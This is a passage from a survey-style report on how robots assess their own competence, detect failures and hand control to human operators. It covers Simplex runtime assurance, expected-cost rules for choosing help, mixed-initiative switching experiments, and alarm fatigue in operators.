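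Building a failure detector separately from the policy removes some of the faults they would otherwise share. Liu and colleagues trained their detector with its own image network and no access to the policy's internal state. Using images alone, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 on one policy, where the better version of SAFE reached 0.69. On a second, stronger policy, it reached 0.84 and SAFE reached 0.87. Separation didn't reduce accuracy much or reliably improve it. Because the detector saw the same kind of camera images as the policy, a smear on the lens could mislead both, and the experiment didn't test for such shared faults.

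Models built separately can also make the same errors. Kaddour and colleagues studied three models from three different companies. In forecasts made before the attempt, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were right, so an operator who relied on unanimous forecasts would usually have been misled. When the models looked for bugs in finished repairs, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were right.

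Checking a system's work against a different kind of evidence seems to help more than using a different reviewer. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 AI agents that wrote and reviewed research papers for 12 weeks. Running the papers' code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. The equivalent for a robot is a physical measurement. For example, a pressure sensor in the gripper detects that the hand is empty whatever the camera shows.

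Separate sensors catch blocked lenses, slipping wheels and bad position estimates. They miss whatever affects every sensor at once, such as thick dust that blocks both a camera and a laser scanner. They also miss misunderstood orders, so a robot that searches the wrong floor but otherwise works properly will trigger no alarm.

### A simple controller that takes over

*Runtime assurance* avoids asking whether the learned system is competent. It checks only whether the system is about to cross a safety limit. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s:

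1. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine.
2. Engineers write a second, much simpler controller and work out mathematically from which states it can still keep the machine within its limits.
3. A small switching program checks the machine's state many times a second.
4. If the next action could take the machine outside that set of states, the simple controller takes over.

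Suppose the rescue robot drives at v = 1 metre per second towards a drop, its brakes slow it by b = 0.5 metres per second squared, and the switch checks every t = 0.2 seconds. It has to take over while the drop is still at least this far away:

distance = vt + v² ÷ 2b = 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres

Runtime assurance doesn't depend on why the learned controller made a mistake, whether it was forgetting, a strange image or a bad plan, or on how confident the controller was. Within its limits, it is therefore the most complete reply to the objection that a failing system can't judge its own competence.

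In 2020 Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated such a design for aircraft taxiing, with a neural network that used camera images to keep the aircraft near the centre line. They added several different monitors and a verified safety mechanism, and the system stayed safe even though the network had defects. Such a demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but it does not establish how often they would fail at an unfamiliar airport.

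The guarantee depends on the switch having accurate information about the machine's state. If its distance to the drop comes from the same faulty vision software, the common fault returns. The guarantee also depends on the engineers' figures being right. On loose gravel that halves its braking, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop and goes over the edge by a metre. Black ice can therefore cause the verified controller to fail as well as the learned one.

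Engineers also have to be able to express the limit as a formula, which is easy for "stay 1.2 metres from the edge" but not possible for "do not overlook survivors". The simple controller also needs a safe action to take, which is harder to arrange for an aircraft in flight than for one on a taxiway.

### Human spot checks

People can catch some of the failures that leave no trace in the robot's data, for example by searching a room again after the robot has reported it empty. They have to choose some of these rooms at random, because checking only where the robot reports low confidence would miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

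Spot checks work well against frequent or lasting faults, including skills lost in retraining, provided the checks cover old tasks too. They often miss rare faults. If the robot wrongly reports 2% of rooms as empty, 30 random checks have only a 45% chance of finding at least one such room. Thirty checks without an error don't rule out an error rate of almost 10%. Spot checks also come too late to stop a robot that is already sliding.

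The human's verdict can also be wrong, since people misjudge robots in systematic ways. In the Carnegie Mellon test, scientists agreed with the AI judge about scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases, and it is unclear who was wrong in the rest. Spot checks are most reliable for establishing plain facts, such as whether somebody is in the room.

### Why lowering autonomy is different from raising it

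Since the errors tend towards overconfidence, a robot's report that it can't continue is more trustworthy than its report that it can. A robot that wrongly lowers its autonomy wastes some of an operator's time, whereas one that wrongly raises it may drive into the pit. Letting a robot reduce its autonomy on its own evidence alone is therefore reasonable, even when that evidence is poor.

Reducing a system's autonomy when its confidence falls has limits. Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident on tasks it was about to complete, and an operator who receives many such false alarms may stop responding to them. Reducing autonomy is also safe only if somebody can take over or the robot has a safe fallback.

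Raising a system's autonomy requires evidence that doesn't come from the part suspected of failing. If a robot slowed down because its camera was dusty, a clear-looking image from that camera is weak evidence that it can speed up again. A short test drive measured by a separate sensor would be better, as would an operator inspecting the lens through a second camera. Self-assessment can do somewhat more where a task is easily repeated. Li and colleagues got better results by letting an agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low than by interrupting it midway. Restarting suits a search for information, but not physical work whose effects can't be undone, such as bringing down a wall.

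## How is a competence deficit turned into a form of human intervention?

A system can decide what kind of human intervention to request by identifying what competence it lacks and choosing the least demanding help that supplies it. A rescue robot that can't identify a shape under the dust needs a person to look at the image and say what the shape is. Steering the robot wouldn't help in that case, but a robot wedged between two slabs does need someone to drive it out.

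### What the human supplies

The modes in the 2021 German white paper rank arrangements by how the human and the robot divide the work. To match help to a deficit, it is more useful to rank it by what the human supplies:

| The human supplies | Deficit it repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The robot can't interpret something it has sensed | The operator looks at the image and confirms that the shape is a person |
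| Approval | The robot has a plan but lacks the permission or certainty to carry it out | The operator lets it enter a closed stairwell |
| A choice between options | The robot has several workable plans and can't rank them | The operator decides which room it should search first |
| A waypoint or subtask | The robot can move safely but can't find a route or the next step | The operator clicks on a point beyond the rubble |
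| Shared steering | The robot can control only part of the movement | The operator steers while the robot brakes for obstacles |
| Full teleoperation | The robot can't control its movement usefully here | The operator works it free from between the slabs |

The human's effort usually increases down the table, but deciding which of two injured people to rescue first can be much harder than steering for a minute.

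Help with a subtask can be as simple as a written instruction. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) describes two robot arms that take apart electric car batteries. The operator writes which components to remove, and language models work out the order, so that the screws on top of a cell come off before the cell. The software rejects plans that include objects the cameras haven't detected. The operator can edit the plan before the arms move and can take control at any time.

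Sometimes a human fills the gap in a robot's competence by choosing a single point. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter et al., 2026) presents a team of exploring robots, some of which carry instruments for analysing rock. When one of these reaches its target, it sends a picture to a scientist, who knows which part of the rock is interesting and selects the exact spot to measure. The robot's operator, who knows how far the arm can bend, then adjusts the arm's planned position so that the instrument can reach that spot.

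Choosing the right kind of help requires some idea of what caused the deficit. Assumption-alignment tracking can supply this, but a failure score alone can't. If the cause is unknown, the operator can look at the video first and take the controls only if that isn't enough.

The human may also refuse to help. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that negotiates with a human partner about who does what. In tests with real people on three tasks, negotiation raised the acceptance rate for the robot's help requests from 55% to 86%. In simulation, the robot could also propose splitting a step so that its partner did only part of it.

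### Fixed thresholds

The simplest rule for choosing the form of human intervention compares the robot's predicted chance of success with fixed limits. For example, the robot might act alone above 95%, ask for approval between 60% and 95%, and hand over control below 60%. Operators can learn such a rule quickly, and an inspector can check whether the robot followed it. But the rule treats a 5% risk of scratching a wall the same as a 5% risk of falling down a lift shaft.

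Thresholds can also reflect how much help is available. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which a robot hands over control if its situation is too novel or too risky. The method measures novelty by training several versions of the policy and checking how much their proposed actions differ. It measures risk as 1 minus a learned estimate of the chance of success. The risk measure catches situations that are familiar but difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

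The human sets a budget for how often the robot should ask for help, such as 1% of time steps. The software then puts each threshold at the level that only the top 1% of previously visited situations exceeded. This spares designers a lot of tuning, but it controls how often the robot asks for help without measuring its competence. An excellent robot would still ask about its worst 1% of situations, while a poor one would get no help with most of its difficulties. Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget at night, when fewer operators are available, though the robot is no more competent then.

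### Expected cost

A more flexible rule estimates what each form of help would cost, including the cost of failures it doesn't prevent, and picks the cheapest. Suppose that a failure costs 100 units. Asking for approval costs 2, and the human stops 80% of the actions that would have failed. Teleoperation costs 12 and succeeds 97% of the time. If p is the robot's chance of succeeding alone, the expected costs are:

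- autonomy: 100 × (1 − p)
- approval: 2 + 0.2 × 100 × (1 − p) = 2 + 20 × (1 − p)
- teleoperation: 12 + 0.03 × 100 = 15

| Chance of success alone | Autonomy | Approval | Teleoperation | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 2.2 | 15 | Autonomy |
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 15 | Approval |
| 50% | 50 | 12 | 15 | Approval |
| 20% | 80 | 18 | 15 | Teleoperation |

Autonomy has the lowest cost above 97.5%, approval between 35% and 97.5%, and teleoperation below 35%. These thresholds depend on the costs assigned. If a failure cost only 10 units, teleoperation would never be worthwhile, because it costs 12 units even when nothing goes wrong.

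The limits also depend on how well the human can perform. Suppose a poor radio link cuts the success rate of teleoperation to 80%. Its expected cost rises to 12 + 20 = 32, while that of approval never exceeds 22. The robot should then ask for approval rather than teleoperation, even when it is almost certain to fail.

That odd result comes from ignoring that the robot still has to do the task some other way after the human rejects an action. If each rejection adds a penalty of 15 units for making a new plan, the expected penalty for approval is 2 + 32 × (1 − p), and teleoperation over the poor link has a lower penalty when p, the robot's chance of success, is below about 6%.

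Errors in the forecast also raise the expected cost, and overconfidence usually raises it more than underconfidence. With the original costs, a robot that forecasts a 98% chance of success when the true chance is 85% will act alone, at an expected cost of 15 instead of 5 for approval. A robot that forecasts 90% when the true chance is 99% will ask for approval, at an expected cost of 2.2 instead of 1. Overconfidence therefore adds 10 units and underconfidence 1.2. Since self-assessments tend towards overconfidence, designers have good reason to make the robot ask at somewhat higher forecasts than the calculation recommends.

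Prohibitions need to stay outside the calculation, as they do in the competence-aware planner.

### Blending human and machine commands

Thresholds and cost estimates both select one arrangement at a time. With continuous blending, the human and the machine issue commands simultaneously, and the system combines them. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tele-rehabilitation with online skill transfer and adaptation in $\mathbb{R}^3 \times S^3$*, use this method for physiotherapy at a distance. The therapist moves one robot arm, and a second arm, which holds the patient's hand, reproduces the exercise:

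command to the patient's robot = η × robot's own command + (1 − η) × therapist's command

Here η is the level of autonomy, from 0 to 1. If the robot's command is a push of 10 newtons and the therapist's is a push of 4 newtons, an η of 0.5 gives a push of 7 newtons.

Two conditions control η. It can rise only after the robot has learned the exercise, which the software judges by how closely the robot's version matches the therapist's. The therapist must also have stopped pushing, because pushing suggests that they want to change something. Ignoring twisting forces, the speed at which η changes is proportional to:

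1 − (therapist's force ÷ force limit)⁴

When the therapist lets go, this term equals 1 and autonomy rises. At the force limit it is 0, and at twice the limit it is 1 − 16 = −15. Pushing at twice the limit therefore lowers autonomy fifteen times as fast as letting go raises it, so the therapist can regain control quickly while the robot takes over gradually.

Ni and colleagues separated learning from autonomy because a robot becomes stiffer as it gains autonomy, and if it stiffens while the therapist is still demonstrating, this distorts the movement it is meant to learn.

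In a test with two real arms, the therapist began a figure-of-eight exercise about 5 seconds into the run. The robot had learned it by about 30 seconds and was fully autonomous at 36. When the therapist pushed again at about 70 seconds, autonomy fell quickly and the robot began to learn the new movement. The test assumed a passive patient and had almost no communication delay. The controller responds only to whether the robot has learned the exercise and whether the therapist is pushing, so it can't detect that an exercise is bad for the patient.

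Blending works well when the human and the machine are trying to do nearly the same thing. If they have different plans, the average of their commands can be worse than either command alone. Suppose a rescue robot plans to pass a post on the left and its operator steers to the right. With equal weights the two commands cancel out, and the robot drives into the post. Blending also requires the human to keep a hand on the controls, which is reasonable for a therapist with one patient but not for an operator with four robots.

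### Who should start the switch

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) of the University of Birmingham tested whether the operator alone should decide when to change a robot's level of autonomy. The robot had two levels, teleoperation and autonomous driving to a point on a map. They compared human-initiative control, in which only the operator could change the level, with mixed-initiative control, in which a program could also change it.

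The program compared the robot's speed with the speed an ideal planner would reach on a map without unexpected obstacles:

smoothed error = 0.06 × (ideal speed − actual speed) + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

In the first version, the program switched control whenever this error exceeded 0.07 metres per second. Smoothing the error lets the program ignore brief pauses. If the robot stops completely, the error is at its maximum of 0.1, and the smoothed error takes about 20 readings to cross the threshold. The program applies the same test to whoever is driving, so control passes from a distracted operator to the robot or from a stuck robot to the operator.

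Chiou and colleagues had tuned these numbers to reproduce the switches that people made in an earlier experiment, but in a pilot test the program switched far too often. They replaced it with a version that grades the error as small, medium or large and doesn't switch while the robot is reversing, because a reversing robot is probably getting out of trouble.

They then ran one experiment in simulation with 16 people and one with a real robot and 12 people. In both, the researchers made driving harder for the robot, for instance with sensor noise or an unexpected box, and distracted the operator with a second task. The table gives averages:

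| | Teleoperation only | Operator switches | Operator or program switches | Program switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: time | – | 419 s | 374 s | 392 s |
| Simulation: workload rating | – | 44 | 33 | 29 |
| Simulation: number of switches | – | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Real robot: time | 366 s | 328 s | 350 s | – |
| Real robot: workload rating | 39 | 26 | 30 | – |
| Real robot: number of switches | – | 9.1 | 15.1 | – |

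In simulation, operators were faster and found the work easier when the program could switch. One operator said that even if they neglected the robot completely, it would at least do something meaningful. But they had all done the human-initiative trial seven months before the other two, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

With the real robot, letting the operator switch modes was clearly better than teleoperation alone. Mixed initiative performed between the two, but its difference from either could be due to chance. The main problem was that the operator and the program overrode each other's choice of mode. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, although their official goal was the middle of the room. The program detected that the robot had stopped making progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operator switched back. Trials in which the program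 switched more often also took longer, but this may be because slow operators give the program more reasons to switch.

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, tested the effect of practice. Ten people used human-initiative control and ten used mixed-initiative control, each for five simulated trials. The first group's average time fell from 291 to 280 seconds and the second group's from 292 to 282, so the two methods performed equally well. Both groups were still slower than an experienced operator, who needed about 272 seconds. The researchers concluded that practice had caused part of the earlier advantage of mixed initiative.

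All the collisions in the 2023 experiment happened under teleoperation. There were few, but they show that handing control to a human is not necessarily the safe choice.

In these results, letting the program initiate switches had little advantage in ordinary driving. It may still be useful as a backup, because an operator who is overwhelmed or has lost the radio link can't switch. None of the three experiments fully tested that situation. People also don't always switch for good reasons. In the 2019 simulation, operators who switched often under one method also did so under the other, and the program working alone needed only about a third as many switches as the operators did.

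### Switching back and forth

Any rule with a single threshold can make the system switch repeatedly between autonomous and human control, because estimates of competence fluctuate. Suppose a robot drives itself when its forecast is at least 70% and hands over to an operator otherwise. If successive forecasts are 72, 69, 71, 68 and 73%, control changes hands four times, although the robot's competence has hardly changed. Each time, the operator has to work out what the robot is doing.

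Separate thresholds for lowering and raising autonomy prevent most of this. If the robot hands over control below 70% but takes it back only above 85%, the same five forecasts cause one switch. Engineers use this principle, *hysteresis*, in thermostats, so that a heater doesn't turn on and off every few seconds.

Comparisons by Hoque and colleagues suggest that a stricter condition for returning control to the robot reduces the number of interventions. In a simulated task in which an arm places a ring over a peg, SafeDAgger, an older method, averaged 3.9 interventions per attempt during training. LazyDAgger, which adds a stricter condition, averaged 1.5. ThriftyDAgger is stricter still and averaged 0.9. With an intervention budget of 1%, the robot hands over control when risk is in the top 1% of what it has encountered before, but takes control back only when risk is below the median and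 its proposed actions are close to the human's.

The drawback is that each intervention lasts longer. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the human as:

burden = number of interventions × (time lost in switching + human actions per intervention)

During training, SafeDAgger needed about 20 human actions per attempt and ThriftyDAgger about 44. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the human less only if each switch takes them more than about eight time steps. An operator who is already watching the robot may switch faster than that, but one who has to turn away from other work probably can't.

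Another way to prevent the conflicts is to make the system wait for a minimum time after each change of level before it may change again. Chiou and colleagues' 2019 program waited a couple of seconds, which was too short because reading a hazard sign or squeezing past a box takes longer. A longer wait would have allowed time for these tasks, but it would also have delayed help when the robot was stuck. Designers can avoid part of this trade-off by applying the wait only to increases in autonomy, so that the robot can always stop and ask for help.

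The third solution is to require human consent before the robot's autonomy increases. This directly addresses the conflict in the real-robot experiment, which began when the program took control from an operator who was still using the robot. But it would also have stopped the program from keeping the robot moving while the operator was busy, which was its most useful function. As a compromise, the program can announce the change and go ahead unless the operator objects within a few seconds, as at the sixth level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This is safer for an idle robot on open ground than for one beside a lift shaft.

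Chiou and colleagues suggest letting the operator and the program negotiate, so that the operator could refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre and the program could insist on taking it in a critical situation. *Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes a software module that resolves conflicts between operator and robot and sets the level of autonomy. Negotiation takes time and attention, so it seems more useful for planned changes than for emergencies. Better information about the operator's intentions might prevent many conflicts. With the information that the operator wanted to read the sign, the program would have had no reason to intervene.

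### Handovers as training data

A handover also produces a record of how a human handled a situation that the robot couldn't. ThriftyDAgger uses these records to retrain the policy after every attempt. In the ring task, the robot started with 30 human demonstrations and then practised for 10,000 time steps, with a human taking over whenever the software asked. Afterwards it worked alone:

| Training method | Successes without help |
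|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24 of 100 |
| Robot asks, one criterion for both directions (SafeDAgger) | 24 of 100 |
| Robot asks, stricter return (LazyDAgger) | 48 of 100 |
| Human decides when to intervene | 57 of 100 |
| Robot asks, using novelty and risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73 of 100 |

The first method received extra demonstrations to make up for the missing interventions, so its poor result suggests that a robot learns more from corrections made when it is struggling. The last two rows are harder to compare because ThriftyDAgger's longer interventions gave it about twice as many human actions per attempt to learn from, which may explain some of its lead. Without either novelty or risk as a criterion, its success fell to 49 of 100.

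When humans could also help after training, ThriftyDAgger and the method in which the human decides when to intervene both succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts. However, the second method requires the human to watch the whole time, while ThriftyDAgger lets the human do other work until the system requests help.

Hoque and colleagues tested this with ten people, each of whom supervised three simulated robots. When participants had to watch the robots and decide for themselves when to help, the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. When ThriftyDAgger requested help, they completed 9.2 with fewer interventions, and participants also played a memory game in between. With LazyDAgger's requests, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and participants scored lower in the game, so the quality of the requests matters as well as who decides when the human helps.

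Ni and colleagues' 2025 controller shortens this cycle to seconds. The therapist's push lowers the robot's autonomy and restarts its learning at the same time. The robot then practises the corrected exercise as soon as it has learned it. The cycle can be this short because the robot learns one repetitive movement with a small model. Retraining a large vision-language-action model takes far more computation and risks catastrophic forgetting.

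Retraining on corrections can also hide a fault. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a section on learning from operation "without concealing hardware drift". For example, if a worn wheel pulls a robot to the left and an operator keeps correcting it, the policy may learn to steer right. The robot then drives straight and stops requesting help, while the wheel continues to wear out. A maintenance team should therefore review the corrections before adding them to the training data.

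### One operator with several robots

Oberacker and colleagues' MOSAIC is a recent example of several forms of help working together in the field. In February 2025 the team tested it in a Swiss quarry, in a mission modelled on prospecting for resources on the Moon. The operator could intervene at three levels:

- *Mission level*: the robots choose their own objectives, such as exploring an area or measuring a rock, and the operator adds, removes or prioritises objectives.
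- *Task level*: the operator sends one robot to a position, starts a ready-made behaviour or supplies a measurement point.
- *Driver level*: the operator steers the robot or its arm directly, while functions such as obstacle avoidance may stay active.

When one robot here can't do a job, another may be able to, so a deficit doesn't always require a human. Each robot scores the open objectives by how well it suits them, how far away they are and how much battery they would use. It leaves an objective alone if another robot has registered a higher score for it. A fast scout without instruments therefore leaves rock measurements to a slower robot that has the instruments.

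The team had five robots, but water damage disabled one scout before the final 40-minute mission. It was the only robot with software for detecting rocks, so the operator had to mark targets by hand from the camera images and the map. The other robots could still drive to the targets and measure them, so the operator supplied the missing information without steering any robot.

Other deficits required manual control. A software fault prevented one scout from choosing its own objectives for part of the mission, and the operator steered it for 17% of the time, partly to use it as a mobile camera. One of the measuring robots needed manual control for 12.4% of the time, mainly for fine positioning before measurements. The remaining two robots needed it for 4.3% and 0.1% of the time.

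The robots completed 14 of 17 measurement tasks, or 82%, and Oberacker and colleagues calculate an "autonomy ratio" of 86%. Even so, the operator was busy for 78% of the mission, with 31% of the operator's time spent on teleoperation, 27% on monitoring and 20% on troubleshooting. Four robots that each need a driver for about 8% of the time occupy one person for roughly a third of the mission. Steering twelve such robots would take almost all of the operator's time.

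The field test had no comparison group with fixed levels of autonomy, so it doesn't establish how much the three levels contributed to the result. The robots also did little of the competence analysis themselves. Operators set each robot's suitability for each type of objective in advance, and usually decided when to step in. For example, the wheeled robot slipped on wet ground in the days before the mission, so the team added a heavy penalty for long drives to its scores. The robot then stayed near its starting point and measured the ground there. The penalty kept it safe, but a robot that measured its own grip could have driven farther where the ground was firm.

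## Do operators decide better when a system reports its competence?

Operators seem to decide better when a robot reports its competence accurately, but they may also follow wrong reports. Most of the direct evidence comes from one online experiment by the Colorado group. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) paired 155 people with a simulated robot that had to cross a grid about 30 squares long and 7 wide.

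### A robot that states its confidence

Participants could drive the robot themselves or let it drive, could switch at any time, and could abort the task. The map was dark except near the robot and where it had already been. Falling into a crater ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself.

Before some tasks, participants saw a report such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", with one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". The software chose the label by simulating the trip 100 times. Before other tasks, participants saw no report. Some participants got random labels, to imitate a robot that assesses itself badly. Some got a robot that also drove badly, choosing its moves at random half the time. No participant knew which version they had.

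Participants failed fewer tasks with accurate reports than with none. The effect was moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for having a good driver instead of a bad one. Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so part of the drop in failures may have come from giving up sooner. Aborting can be the right decision, but the robot doesn't reach its goal. The result is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated all the tasks as independent even though each person did about eight of them.

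To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues compared how many moves each side made:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) ÷ (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, the result is (24 − 6) ÷ 30 = 0.6. Participants did significantly more of the driving themselves after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "good" and "very good" ones. They still let the robot drive some of the time after a bad report, which the researchers thought might be a bias towards automation.

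The bonus payments may be another explanation. Participants lost 5 points for a failure and 0.1 for each manual move, so driving 30 squares by hand lost them 3 points even if it went well. Letting the robot drive lost them nothing unless it failed. Over that distance, letting the robot drive the whole way would lose fewer points on average until its chance of failure exceeded 60%, so a participant could reasonably leave a "bad" robot in charge.

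Accurate reports slightly increased how much participants said they trusted the robot, but the increases weren't statistically significant. Good driving, by contrast, raised trust by at least one standard deviation. The reports may still have worked, because people should rely less on a robot for a task when it correctly predicts trouble. Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a report works.

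Most worryingly, participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A report can improve an operator's decisions only to the extent that the system's self-assessment is accurate, and self-assessments tend to be overconfident.

*'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes better performance and increased trust. Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under the same 155-person study, so these results do not come from a second experiment.

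University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024) describes a field test by the same group, a two-week simulated Mars mission in the Utah desert where a crew of six used a four-wheeled robot to film survey sites. Before each task, the robot reported whether it could reach the area, avoid obstacles and return before its battery ran out. The robot completed every survey the crew requested. The test shows that a crew in spacesuits can use such a robot, but it doesn't show that the reports improved the crew's decisions, because there was no robot without reports for comparison.

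### Who steps in, and when

A report is most useful to someone who can't judge the robot by watching it. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied how this ability varies. The study's simulator used the software and tunnel maps of an Australian team that had competed in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore underground. The 27 participants were staff and PhD students: 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and 5 experienced operators.

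Everyone watched the same four recorded runs, in which the robot eventually got stuck or took a wasteful route. They could intervene once per run by giving the robot a point to drive to. The run then stopped, and the researchers simulated what would have happened next.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot standing still near a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to free itself. One intermediate participant waited 10–20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time.

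Operators who intervened early often gave poor help. After a novice's intervention, the robot explored about as much as it would have alone, and sometimes less. In one tunnel, experienced operators pointed the robot away from the obstacle, while novices sent it back into the narrow passage where it was having trouble. In another tunnel, the robot did better without human help, because it made no serious mistake until late in the run and few participants noticed that mistake.

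Novices nevertheless rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for the intermediate group, though only 19 people answered. An operator's own confidence is therefore a bad guide to whether they need a competence report.

Most participants said afterwards that they wanted the robot to ask for help. Novices had the clearest preference for this, because they were unsure which signs mattered. Experienced operators leaned towards stepping in on their own initiative, because they could spot an inefficient route before the robot got stuck. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a system should allow both. However, the difference between the groups' preferences wasn't statistically significant, and with five experienced operators it could easily be due to chance. The timing tests also treated the 108 runs as independent, although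 each participant completed four of them.

They suggest adapting the requests to the operator by giving novices more guidance and interrupting experts less. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the robot never asked for help or reported its competence. A report might have helped novices most by showing that the robot still predicted it would free itself.

### How much training operators need

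Operators of a robot with variable autonomy need more than an hour's practice to reach their best performance, according to the five-trial experiment by Chiou and colleagues. Their 20 participants had 20–25 minutes of standard training. Before the trials, each had to finish an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision, despite sensor noise and a distracting puzzle. Participants who failed had to repeat the course.

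The researchers found no point at which participants stopped improving. But by the last trial, participants were only about 3% slower than the experienced operator, who was also one of the experimenters and knew the simulated building well.

When both he and the software could switch control, he let the robot drive itself 59% of the time, compared with 77% for participants in their last trial, and he switched more often than they did. His skill seems to have included knowing when to take over, which a short course in steering doesn't teach. But he was the only such operator, so the difference could also reflect personal style.

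Chiou and colleagues recommend training people until their performance is steady rather than for a fixed time. Emergencies don't always leave time for this. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster, robot operators had to learn on the job how to open doors and drive over rubble, while wearing protective clothing. Before an emergency, a team could also have operators review their own takeovers. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes this kind of review for people supervising two simulated ground vehicles, with the obstacles and each vehicle's autonomy highlighted in colour.

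None of these three experiments is strong evidence about rescue teams. All of them used simulated robots, and only the grid experiment tested competence reports. Its participants were a broad group of online workers aged 23 to 77, but they were playing a short game for small bonuses. The other two experiments had 27 and 20 participants, and nobody's safety depended on what they did.

### What a report should contain

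A useful report contains the outcome at risk, the cause and the help the robot needs. The rescue robot might report, "I am unlikely to reach the stairwell in time because my left track is slipping on loose rubble. Please choose another route." The outcome shows the operator how urgent the problem is. The cause lets them check the report against the video, and the request saves them from working out what to do.

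The label in the 2022 experiment covered only the outcome. That was enough for a game with two modes of control, but a real operator may have to choose between confirming an image, picking a route and steering. A robot also needs to report a lack of permission separately, because "bad confidence" would suggest that it is unable to enter the stairwell when the real reason is that it isn't allowed to.

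Reports made before departure go out of date, so each report should also show when the robot last assessed itself. In the interface for *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the supervisor could set the time limit that counted as success and ask for a new assessment at any moment. The paper also suggests using "fair", the middle of the scale, to prompt the supervisor to watch more closely without taking over.

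*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) separates the robot's assessment of its proficiency, its communication of that assessment and the human's understanding of it. In a fourth stage, the robot models what the human intends and believes. Separating the stages helps locate faults. If operators ignore a correct warning, for instance, a better failure detector won't help.

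Designers can express confidence as a number, a verbal label or an explanation, and each has a weakness. A number such as 87% looks more exact than a forecast from 25 simulated trips can be. Labels are quick to read but don't show the cutoffs that designers chose. On a scale from −1 to +1, a score of 0.6 was "good" in the 2022 experiment but would have been "very good" in the Colorado group's later aircraft study. An explanation takes longer to read, and an operator may accept a bad forecast because the explanation is plausible.

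It is still unclear which of these leads to the best decisions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which deals with software agents, calls for user studies comparing numbers, categories and behaviour such as asking a clarifying question. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compares brief and detailed feedback, on a screen and by sound, but the feedback concerns the robot's estimate of what its user wants, so the results may not apply to feedback about the robot's limits.

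### When operators stop listening

Frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore correct alarms. Competence reports are likely to have this problem when failures are rare, because even a fairly accurate detector then produces mostly false alarms.

Alarm fatigue already affects hospital staff and computer security teams. According to figures from the security company Vectra AI, cited in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, leave 67% of them unhandled and consider 83% false. The paper also cites research in which 85% to 99.4% of hospital alarms were invalid. In one study reviewed in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. These are people's own accounts of their work, and a nurse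 surrounded by monitors hears far more alarms than the operator of one robot.

Experiments with drivers give less consistent results. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* summarises evidence that false alerts damage a system's credibility and make people less likely to comply next time. But in an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies also found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found an advantage in false alarms, because people who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

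The best evidence for robots comes from the tunnel-exploring robot that learned when to ask for help. Jiang and colleagues compared its learned policy with a simple threshold rule on a physical robot, while participants also classified objects. With the learned policy, the robot asked for help less often, and participants had a lower workload and performed better. Participants found the alerts most useful as reminders to check on the robot when they were busy with the other task. The learned policy also asked at different moments, so better timing may have helped as much as fewer interruptions.

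The earlier a warning comes, the more likely the danger is to pass by itself, but a later warning leaves the operator less time to act. A robot that asks for help the moment it stops will often free itself before the operator responds, and the operator will remember the request as a false alarm. Waiting ten seconds would avoid many of these false alarms on level ground, but could be too long when the robot is sliding towards a drop.

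Even a correct alarm can be useless. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms from nuisance alarms, which are raised without regard to context. If an operator has already taken the controls because a track is slipping, another warning about the track only distracts them. The software could hold back such warnings, since it has a record of who is driving.

### When a report reassures too much

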